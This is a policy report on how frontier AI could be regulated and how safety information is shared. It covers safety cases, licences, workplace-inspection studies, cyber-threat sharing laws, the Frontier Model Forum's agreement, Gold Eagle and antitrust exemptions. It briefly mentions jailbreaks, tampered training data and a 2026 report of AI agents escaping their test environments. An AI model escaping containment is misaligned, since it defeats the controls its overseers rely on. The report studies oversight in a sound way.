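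There is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective. Critics fear that safety cases give false assurance, and at least one disaster supports this concern. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

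### The licence

A licensing requirement makes an activity illegal without the state's permission. In the United States, nobody may build or run a commercial nuclear reactor without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The applicant must submit a detailed safety analysis and prove that the plant meets the Commission's requirements. The licence then imposes conditions for as long as the reactor runs.

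The Commission can also intervene later, without waiting for an accident. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

A licensing regulator may require a safety case as part of the application, so licensing and safety-case duties can overlap. Licensing adds a permission that the state can revoke. It also makes the state partly answerable for what it permits, and the cost of applying may keep smaller companies out.

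A regulator can spend years examining a reactor, but it would have to decide on AI models very quickly or hold up each release. Licensing the company rather than each model would avoid some of this delay, but the regulator would learn less about any particular model. Legislators would also have to decide whether a developer needs permission before training a model, before using it internally or only before releasing it. The MONITOR Act, a bill before Congress, proposes a licence for frontier AI.

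### Theft of model weights under each form

The table applies the five forms to a developer whose weights would be dangerous if stolen. The general duty follows the British version, and the specific security measures are examples.

| Form | What the developer must do | Who must prove what | When the state can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty | Keep the risk of theft as low as is reasonably practicable | The state proves a risk to people; the developer proves that doing more was not reasonably practicable | Once the risk exists |
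| Detailed rule | For example, require two people to approve every copy of the weights | The state proves a breach of the rule | Once the breach occurs |
| Duty to plan | Write a security plan and follow it | The state proves that the plan is missing or that the developer departed from it | Once either happens |
| Safety case | Argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk of theft is acceptable | The developer persuades the regulator | Before the developer trains or uses the model, if the law requires acceptance first |
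| Licence | Obtain permission and meet its security conditions | The developer proves that it qualifies | Before work starts, and later by suspending the licence |

All five forms let the state act before a theft, which matters because nobody can reliably recover a copied file. Under the first three, a developer with poor security can carry on until an inspector finds the problem. Under a safety case or a licence, the developer has to present its security for approval before it starts, though a regulator without good security experts might approve poor security anyway.

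If a theft happens, the victims would still need to sue for compensation. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm done by third parties if the operators failed to take adequate security measures, and think AI developers should bear similar responsibility.

### Does enforcement reduce harm?

Inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had an accident. Injuries usually fall again after an unusually bad year, even without an inspection, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of inspections.

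*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided this problem by studying random inspections. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency inspected some workplaces in dangerous industries that it had chosen by lottery. The researchers compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not inspected. All belonged to single-site companies with at least ten employees. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said the researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of using employers' injury logs. Inspectors often make companies keep fuller logs, so an inspection can appear to cause injuries.

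Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than expected from the comparison group, though the true reductions could plausibly have been as small as 2% and 8%. The decline in injuries lasted at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses, and 4.4% of the inspected companies did not survive until 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others. But their estimate of the effect on sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 8%.

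The lottery was not quite a controlled experiment, because the researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn its names and had to assemble the comparison group themselves. The Department of Labor's review therefore rates the study's causal evidence as "moderate".

A later randomized study of federal inspections, Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, covers 13,251 workplaces that entered OSHA's lottery between 2001 and 2010. Those that OSHA selected had 3% fewer injuries that kept someone off work, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that each inspection under the federal programme reduced injuries by 9% over five years. The 3% figure is lower partly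 because it includes selected workplaces that OSHA never inspected. Inspections therefore probably reduce ordinary injuries, but perhaps by only a few percent.

These studies have little bearing on rare disasters. Suppose each workplace had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster every year. The expected number of disasters among California's 409 inspected workplaces over five years would be about 0.2, so the effect would be undetectable even if inspections prevented every disaster.

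Fewer ordinary injuries may not mean less danger of a disaster. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

Levine also notes that the California study could not measure how much the threat of inspection made other companies more careful. For frontier AI, that threat may account for most of the effect of inspections, because a regulator could inspect every developer and all of them would know it. But researchers would then have no uninspected developers for comparison, and observing five developers for ten years provides only 50 company-years of data. They would have to study more frequent events, such as security breaches or models getting out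 of their test environments, and would still need to show that reducing those events makes a catastrophe less likely.

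## How do information-sharing bodies work in other industries?

Attackers reuse their methods, so a break-in at one bank is often a warning to the next. In more than twenty American industries, companies pass such warnings to each other through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). Most ISACs are non-profit bodies that the member companies run and pay for, and joining is voluntary.

Suppose a bank's security staff discover an email attachment that steals employees' passwords. They collect details that would help other banks recognise it, such as the sender's address, a digital fingerprint of the file and the internet address to which it sends the passwords. They remove the names of customers and employees and, if they prefer, the name of the bank. They then submit the report through the ISAC's secure website and mark how widely it may be shared. ISACs generally use a colour code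 called the Traffic Light Protocol, in which red restricts a report to its recipients and green lets them share it within their community.

The ISAC's analysts check whether the report is believable, compare it with other reports and grade its urgency. They then warn other members, whose systems can often block the harmful address automatically. The grading matters because a large company's security staff get far more alerts than they can read. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, an essay from the information technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, lists prioritising alerts among an ISAC's main jobs. ISACs also trade warnings with each other and with the government, so IT-ISAC sees no need for the separate AI-ISAC that the Trump administration proposed in 2025.

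The model goes back to Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Clinton signed in May 1998. Officials feared that an attacker could use computers to cripple the privately owned power, telephone and banking systems on which the government depended. The directive encouraged the owners to set up a centre that would gather, analyse and pass on information about attacks. It suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, as a partial model, but left the design to the companies. The directive envisaged a single centre, but industries set up their own, starting with finance in 1999. The directive did not oblige anyone to share information, and a president could not use a directive to shield companies from the lawsuits that sharing might bring.

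### Why companies hold back

Reporting an attack can harm the company that reports it. Congress tried to reduce the legal risks with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) and Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) list most of the act's protections, and Mayer Brown (2025) describes another, a restriction on regulators.

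| What a company may fear | What the 2015 Act provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sues over the monitoring or the sharing | No liability for monitoring systems or sharing threat information as the Act allows | Customers can still sue over the breach itself |
| Officials treat an exchange between competitors as collusion | An antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information | Price-fixing remains illegal |
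| A regulator uses the report against the company | Limits on what agencies may do with shared information | The regulator may learn the same facts elsewhere |
| The public finds out | Exemption from freedom-of-information laws | Other laws may require the company to tell its customers |
| Rivals learn business secrets | The company keeps its trade secret protection and legal privilege | Rivals in the same ISAC still read the warning |

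The Act protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", such as the fingerprint of the malicious attachment, and "defensive measures", such as a rule that blocks it. Before sharing, they must remove personal information not directly related to the threat. Privacy was one of the main worries when Congress debated the bill. However, the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by seven inspectors general, found no known harm to Americans' privacy in 2023 and 2024.

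Some of these fears were probably exaggerated. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. The fear of being sued over the breach itself is more realistic, and the Act does not remove that risk. If it did, a company with poor security could escape liability by filing a report.

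### Two lapses and a third deadline

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed at the end of September 2025, as the federal government was about to shut down. Congress revived it on 12 November. It lapsed again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which took the dates from federal guidance. The February renewal applied retroactively to the previous September, as Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains. That renewal ran until 30 September 2026, and a stopgap funding law then moved the expiry to 11 December.

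In late November Congress still had not agreed on a longer renewal. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act through 2035, but the Senate version contains no such renewal. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) attributes much of the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Paul wants any long renewal to include limits on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that runs much of the government's sharing, because he believes the agency has threatened free speech.

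The lapses have done little visible harm so far. Michael Daniel heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange data on attacks. In *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015* (2025), he warned that failing to renew the law would be a considerable blow to cybersecurity. But by October 2026 he had not seen much change in sharing, even without a long-term renewal, Bureaucracy Times reports. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) also judged that the first lapse had a limited effect.

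This is only weak evidence that the protections don't matter. The longer lapse lasted six weeks, and companies had good reason to expect a renewal. A company deciding whether to build a sharing system it would use for years might be more cautious than one whose system is already running.

### Private talks with officials

Some information doesn't fit into a machine-readable warning. Power companies might want to tell officials privately how long it would take to restore the grid if attackers destroyed several large transformers. But the Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires groups that advise the government to hold open meetings and publish records.

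In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), whose meetings were exempt from these requirements. Companies in each sector formed one council, the government bodies that dealt with them formed another, and the two councils could meet in private. The Trump administration abolished CIPAC in March 2025 with little explanation. According to Smart Cities Dive, industry representatives said that their sectors then stopped discussing some sensitive subjects with the government.

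DHS announced a replacement in mid-2026, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It keeps the sector councils and adds councils for regions, industries that span several sectors and problems that cross sectors. Its initial term is two years, which DHS can renew. CISA must approve the members, whereas CIPAC's industry councils had largely organised themselves. In HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official, writes that closer federal control could make the discussions less candid.

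The main dispute is about liability. Smart Cities Dive reports that ANCHOR-CI lacks the protections that CIPAC offered. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's ISAC, said that companies had counted on those protections when they discussed their weaknesses. Jennifer Lyn Walker, his counterpart for infrastructure at the water sector's ISAC, also found the omission concerning. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed the new system.

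It is unclear which protection has been lost. CIPAC's main legal advantage appears to have been its exemption from the open-meeting rules, and CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* quotes the founding notice as giving ANCHOR-CI the same exemption. The 2015 Act separately protects threat indicators while it is in force. But a frank conversation about how badly a sector would cope with an attack may not count as sharing an indicator, so companies' lawyers could reasonably want more protection.

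### Why a company might listen and not share

Even a company with no legal worries may prefer to receive warnings without sending any. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), by the economists Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn, models this problem. When two firms in the model share what they learn, each benefits from part of the other's security spending and so spends less on its own. Overall security can rise or fall as a result, but a firm can spend less to reach the level of security it would have chosen without sharing.

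Suppose a breach would cost either of two firms $100 million (all figures here are invented). If a firm spends *e* million dollars a year on protection, its yearly chance of a breach is 0.36/(1 + *e*). A firm on its own minimizes its total cost by spending $5 million a year, which reduces the chance to 6%. Its expected loss is then $6 million a year, for a total cost of $11 million.

Now suppose the firms share information, and what each learns gives it protection worth a quarter of what the other spends. Each can cut its spending to $4 million and still be as safe as before, because it gets another $1 million of protection from its partner. If preparing the reports and having lawyers check them costs each firm $0.5 million, its total cost is $10.5 million, so both save money.

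But firm B could save more by reading firm A's reports without sharing its own. A would then learn nothing from B and go back to spending $5 million. B would get $1.25 million of protection from A's reports and need to spend only $3.75 million itself.

| Total yearly cost, in millions of dollars | B shares | B only listens |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A 10.5, B 10.5 | A 11.5, B 9.75 |
| A only listens | A 9.75, B 11.5 | A 11, B 11 |

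A and B each pay less by keeping quiet, whatever the other does. Both therefore keep quiet and pay $11 million each, although they would have paid $10.5 million each if both had shared. This is free riding, and Gordon and his colleagues conclude that sharing arrangements need some additional incentive to overcome it. A law like the 2015 Act can reduce the half-million-dollar cost of sharing, but even if sharing were free, neither firm in the example would gain from sharing its own information.

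Real ISACs have some defences against this. Their members deal with each other for years, and people who have received useful warnings often feel obliged to return the favour. Staff can also notice who never contributes. Anonymous reporting weakens these defences because members can't tell which companies send the warnings.

### The federal automated system

The government's own sharing system, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), shows that legal protection is not enough. CISA has run this free service since 2016. Each participant connects a server that sends and receives threat indicators without anyone having to read them first.

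In 2024 the DHS inspector general reported that participation in AIS had fallen from 304 organisations in 2020 to 135 in 2022. The number of indicators shared had fallen by 93%, from about 12 million a year to about 800,000. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* recounts that most of the lost indicators had come from a single federal agency, which stopped contributing because of security concerns about transferring its data. CISA had also paused its promotion of the service in May 2022, and the investigators never found out why. At least one major organisation discovered AIS only through its own research.

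More than half the participants left, many of them presumably because the warnings they received were not worth the trouble of maintaining the connection, even at no charge. Free riding can't explain all of the decline, because a free rider would have stayed connected and contributed nothing. A loss of legal protection can't explain it either, because the 2015 Act was in force throughout those two years.

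The number of indicators then recovered to more than 10 million in 2024. DHS OIG's next review, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), traces most of the recovery to one cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. If that platform left, the total could collapse again. The service still had only 105 participants and cost about $1 million a month to run, or more than $100,000 a year per participant.

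The inspector general asked 135 AIS participants for their views, and only 10 replied. Those 10 called AIS useful, but they may well have been the most satisfied. The number of indicators shared is also a poor measure of usefulness, because listing addresses that attackers have already abandoned will not stop an attack.

Agencies and companies also share warnings outside AIS, by email, in written reports and in person, and the joint inspectors general found that sharing as a whole improved in 2023 and 2024. Wiley Rein credits the 2015 Act with helping companies and the FBI respond to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that broke into American telephone networks. Their cooperation was plausibly useful, but nobody can know how the response would have gone without the Act.

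### How aviation gets people to report mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, outside Washington, and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

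The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA, which has no power over them, to collect the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can now write to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System about anything that seemed unsafe. Analysts read each report and may telephone the writer with questions. They then remove the identifying details and return the part of the form with the writer's name on it. If the danger is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They also add the anonymous report to a public database.

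The FAA promises not to use these reports to punish people, unless they concern accidents or crimes, which the confidentiality does not cover. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will still normally waive the penalty, provided that the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

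The waiver gives pilots a personal reason to report, which the two firms in the example lack. People have sent NASA more than two million reports since 1976. The waiver is attractive because the FAA might discover the violation anyway and impose a penalty. A promise not to punish would give people much less reason to report in an industry with few enforceable rules.

Companies may also be harder than pilots to persuade to report mistakes. A bank that admits to losing passwords might lose customers, whereas a pilot who admits to misreading an instruction doesn't. Because reporting is voluntary, NASA cannot tell from the number of reports how common a mistake is, since a rise may mean only that more people have decided to report it.

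### Compulsory reports

If the law requires a company to report incidents, the company can't just receive information from others without sharing its own. In March 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which will require covered companies to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Some states have since made reporting mandatory for serious AI incidents.

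CIRCIA complements the 2015 Act. The Congressional Research Service describes sharing under the earlier law as continual and in all directions, to prevent attacks, while CIRCIA provides for occasional, one-way reports about attacks that have already happened. An ISAC may learn of a suspicious email before anyone opens it. CISA would have no right to a report unless the email led to serious disruption or some other substantial harm, so it could miss the equivalent of the near misses that pilots report to NASA.

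The law gives companies some protection in return for reporting. CISA cannot release their reports under freedom-of-information law, and regulators may not base enforcement action solely on them. If a company fails to report, CISA can issue a subpoena and ask the Justice Department to enforce it in court. Information that a company gives up only under subpoena can go to regulators and prosecutors, so reporting on time is safer.

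None of this is in operation yet, because the duties depend on a detailed rule from CISA. The agency's draft, published in April 2024, would cover an estimated 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Companies objected to its breadth, the cost of complying and the overlap with reports they already make to other agencies. CISA then missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and two later targets. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the review was still pending on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after Congress passed the law. By contrast, AIS, which is voluntary, was running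 within months of the 2015 Act.

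## What safety information do AI developers share, and with whom?

Frontier developers share some safety information with each other and with the US government, mostly without any legal duty to do so. Outsiders know roughly what kinds of information they share, but very little about how much they share or whether it has prevented any harm.

Suppose a user finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain something its safeguards should block, such as how to make a nerve agent. The developer can close the user's account and repair the safeguard. It can also warn other developers, whose models may have the same weakness. If someone has already been hurt, the law may also require it to notify the government. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls the repair incident response, the warning information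 sharing, and the notification incident reporting.

The Forum, a non-profit through which the largest American developers cooperate on safety, published this brief because people often use the three terms interchangeably. The Forum separates sharing from reporting, much as the 2015 Act and CIRCIA do for cyberattacks, and stresses that sharing depends on trust. If a company had to report any near miss it told a rival about, its lawyers would probably advise staff to tell rivals less. The Forum therefore wants precisely defined reporting duties and would leave near misses to voluntary channels. A narrow duty would also suit the companies that fund the Forum, so its advice is not disinterested, but NASA's reporting system for pilots similarly distinguishes near misses from accidents.

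### The agreement between six developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. All six signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, Forum staff had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers.

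The agreement covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and tampered training data. It also covers threats to models, such as groups that try to break into them, and "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Warnings about flaws and threats resemble what banks tell each other through an ISAC. Information about capabilities is more sensitive, because a developer that reveals what its unreleased model can do also reveals how far ahead of its rivals it is.

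Members may use what they receive only for listed safety or security purposes, such as designing tests or improving the detection of misuse. A company that learns of a rival's new capability may not use the information to build a better product. This restriction seems hard to enforce, since engineers who have read about the capability can't forget it when they work on their own products.

Only members of the Frontier Model Forum receive the information shared through it. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how it might share information with governments, and it told a government workshop that month that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting. Four of its six members (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft) have separate agreements with CAISI, the US government's AI testing body.

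The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* gives the fullest public account of the first year. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the shared material to write guidance and build test datasets for biology and cybersecurity questions that could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The Forum reported that the exchange had helped members make their models safer.

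The update contains no figures or specific cases, so nobody outside the Forum can check this. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had already rated how members implement and use the agreement as unclear. Outsiders don't know how many warnings each member has sent, how quickly the others acted on them, or whether one of the six receives warnings but rarely shares its own. The members would presumably notice a free rider in such a small group.

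A count of warnings would not be very informative either, since most could come from one source. A single platform supplied most of the indicators in the federal AIS system. The number of days that usually pass between one member's discovery of a serious jailbreak and the last member's repair would be more useful, and the Forum could publish it without describing the jailbreak. The Forum has started work on a common measure of severity. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the Forum's proposal to grade jailbreaks by how much dangerous capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. Security staff already grade ordinary software flaws in a similar way to help decide what to fix first.

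Journalists have independently reported one use of the channel. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg story published by the Hindustan Times in April 2026, reports that the three companies use the Forum to share information about "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor trains its own model on a better model's answers without permission. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part. Distillation is a safety problem because the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. It also reportedly costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. Each company therefore has a commercial reason to share information, which it may lack when a warning would benefit only the public.

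### What the government has set up

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published a playbook for sharing AI security information in January 2025. About 150 specialists from government and industry helped write it after two exercises in which they rehearsed responding to an attack on an AI system. Companies can voluntarily email reports to CISA, which promised to explain how it might use the information it received. *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025) lists what a report should include: a description of the incident or flaw, how the company detected it, and which AI systems and users it affects.

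In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC devoted to AI. Each existing centre serves an industry, such as banking or water, and according to Cybersecurity Dive this would be the first to serve a technology. By February 2026 the plan had produced only a draft memo. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that he knew of no timetable and that officials were still weighing several options (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*). He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. In June Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, urged Congress to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). A private organisation in Florida has called itself the AI-ISAC since October 2025, but it is not the federal centre.

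The newest AI models can find more flaws in other companies' software than its maintainers can keep up with. In June 2026 President Trump ordered several agencies to set up a clearinghouse for these flaws, which the White House announced on 14 July as Gold Eagle. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure send in the flaws they find. Gold Eagle checks that each flaw is real, removes duplicates and passes the rest to whoever can repair the software. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage it jointly.

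Hadas Gold (2026) reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that officials would not name the companies taking part. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how much of the industry the clearinghouse reaches.

| Channel | Who takes part | What they exchange | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six developers | Flaws in models, threats to them, dangerous capabilities | Running since March 2025 |
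| CAISI agreements | CAISI and five developers, each separately | Access to models for testing, and the results | Running |
| CISA playbook | Any company that builds or uses AI | Reports of AI security incidents and flaws | Available since January 2025 |
| Gold Eagle | Three agencies, AI developers, infrastructure operators | Software flaws that AI models find | Announced in July 2026 |
| Federal AI-ISAC | Undecided | Warnings about AI security threats | Apparently still only a plan |

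None of these channels requires a developer to tell anyone about a dangerous failure of its own model. On 12 November 2026 the president's AI task force discussed national standards for reporting such incidents but announced no decision, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

### Work that neither side can do alone

A question about enriching uranium may come from a student, a power engineer or someone who wants a bomb. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, knows which technical details suggest a weapons project. Much of that knowledge is secret, so the agency can't simply share it with a company. Anthropic has the model and its users' conversations, but sharing those conversations with the agency would invade the users' privacy.

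The agency gave Anthropic's engineers a list of warning signs that it could safely share. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones, and tested it on artificial conversations. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier had been right 96% of the time in preliminary tests and that it had started using it on real conversations. The company also planned to share the method with the Forum so that other developers could build their own classifiers.

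The accuracy figure comes from Anthropic's own test on artificial conversations, which may be easier to classify than those of a person hiding their purpose. False alarms are also a problem when dangerous conversations are rare. If one nuclear conversation in 100,000 were dangerous, a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000 would raise about 100 false alarms for every dangerous conversation. Even so, a company working from public textbooks would probably have built a worse classifier, and the agency could not have built one that ran inside Anthropic's systems.

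Gold Eagle depends on a similar division of knowledge. An AI developer can find a flaw in a program used in hospitals, but it usually can't repair the program or tell which hospitals use it. A hospital can install a repair but may never have found the flaw itself. The government can also see what different companies are working on, so it can stop three developers from spending weeks on the same flaw while nobody examines a different one.

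### When does cooperation become collusion?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Two developers that exchange the text of a jailbreak are unlikely to violate it, because the exchange doesn't affect prices or what either of them sells. Officials took the same view of sharing cyber threat information in a 2014 statement. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the statement does not necessarily cover talks about the pace of development, model capabilities or release timing.

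Agreements to slow down carry the most legal risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could see one as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Customers waiting for a better model are equally worse off whether developers delay it for safety or to save money. A company that delays a release on its own avoids this risk because the Act's ban on collusion applies only to agreements, but it may lose business to a rival that doesn't wait.

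Companies have also had less official guidance since 2024, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026) describes the agencies' search for a replacement, which they began in February 2026 without committing to issue one or to a date.

People disagree about whether developers need an antitrust exemption. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for a narrow one. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies fear it would strengthen the largest developers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, called the idea "moat-digging". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane,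 said in September that his company saw no need for a waiver in its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any developer with concerns.

Some of this disagreement comes from treating different kinds of cooperation as the same. Exchanging jailbreaks probably needs no antitrust exemption, but a joint delay might well need one. Assurances from officials have limited value because customers and competitors can bring their own antitrust suits and win triple damages. One lawsuit already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow progress, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

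On 13 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would create an exemption (Congressional Record, 2026). It would let companies exchange information or practical help on certain AI risks if they acted in good faith and exclusively for security. These risks include help with weapons of mass destruction, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of control over an AI system and theft of models by foreign adversaries. An exchange could still qualify if an insubstantial part of it served another purpose. Companies that receive the information would need internal controls to prevent its use for anything else. The exemption would not cover fixing prices, dividing up markets, organising boycotts or discussing costs.

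The amendment would also let competitors agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of models. Suppose three developers want to hold back any model that can design a dangerous virus until they have a reliable way to stop misuse. They would first have to write to the Attorney General, describing the risk and the planned restriction, but would not have to wait for approval. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they seemed to be acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition.

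If a customer sued, the three developers would have to prove that the exemption applied. This could be difficult, because a delay that reduces the risk of a pandemic also saves each company money it would have spent racing the others, and they would have to persuade a court that this saving was not part of the delay's purpose. A cautious lawyer might therefore still advise against a joint delay, though exchanging technical warnings would carry less legal risk than it does now.

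The amendment's progress is hard to follow. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the Senate failed to open debate on the defence bill the day after Schiff and Banks filed the amendment. In September Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person, that the measure had gone into the bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Ashley Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year. By late November Congress had not agreed on a final bill, so developers could not yet rely on any exemption.

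### Companies outside the channels, and officials inside them

The Forum's six members include most of the leading American developers, but not xAI or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Missing members matter more for AI misuse than they would in banking. A bank that blocks a malicious email protects its own customers even if other banks do nothing. But someone who wants help with a nerve agent needs only one capable model that will give it, so repairing a jailbreak in six models achieves much less if a seventh still has the flaw. The Forum said in February 2026 that it intended to try sharing with other frontier developers. But each new member makes a leak more likely, and a leaked collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers.

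Members can also stay silent. After AI agents escaped from their test environments in 2026, developers often took weeks or months to disclose the escapes, and CNA reports that in some cases independent researchers discovered them first. The developers may have warned each other sooner, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

Telling the government about a model's dangerous abilities carries a different risk, because the officials who want this information may respond by restricting the model. Shortly before announcing Gold Eagle, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model. The government had also imposed an export ban on Anthropic, which it later lifted. CAISI is not a regulator, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls. Some companies have hesitated to give the White House sensitive information about AI and cybersecurity,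 according to TechTarget's *News brief*, though their reasons may include ordinary commercial secrecy.

Aviation deals with this by having NASA collect the reports and leaving enforcement to the FAA. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, treats whether reports go to a regulator or a non-regulator as an important design choice. But aviation's solution only partly fits frontier AI. NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report about a misread instruction and still warn other pilots. A report that a new model can design viruses is hard to make anonymous because so few companies could have built it, and the public would expect officials who learned of such a model to act.

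A compromise would let officials act on the danger but not punish the company for reporting it. The Schiff-Banks amendment contains a small protection of this kind. The Attorney General could use a notice of a joint delay only to decide whether to ask a court to stop the delay, and would have to keep the notice from the public. The amendment offers no such protection to a developer that tells CAISI what its new model can do.

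## Have voluntary safety programmes reduced harm in other industries?

The sharing arrangements between AI developers are too new and too private for outsiders to measure their effect. Other industries have run voluntary programmes for decades, and economists have compared participants in some of them with companies that stayed out.

### Responsible Care

The best-studied programme is the American chemical industry's Responsible Care. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans who viewed the chemical industry favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association started the programme in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Members agreed to follow more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

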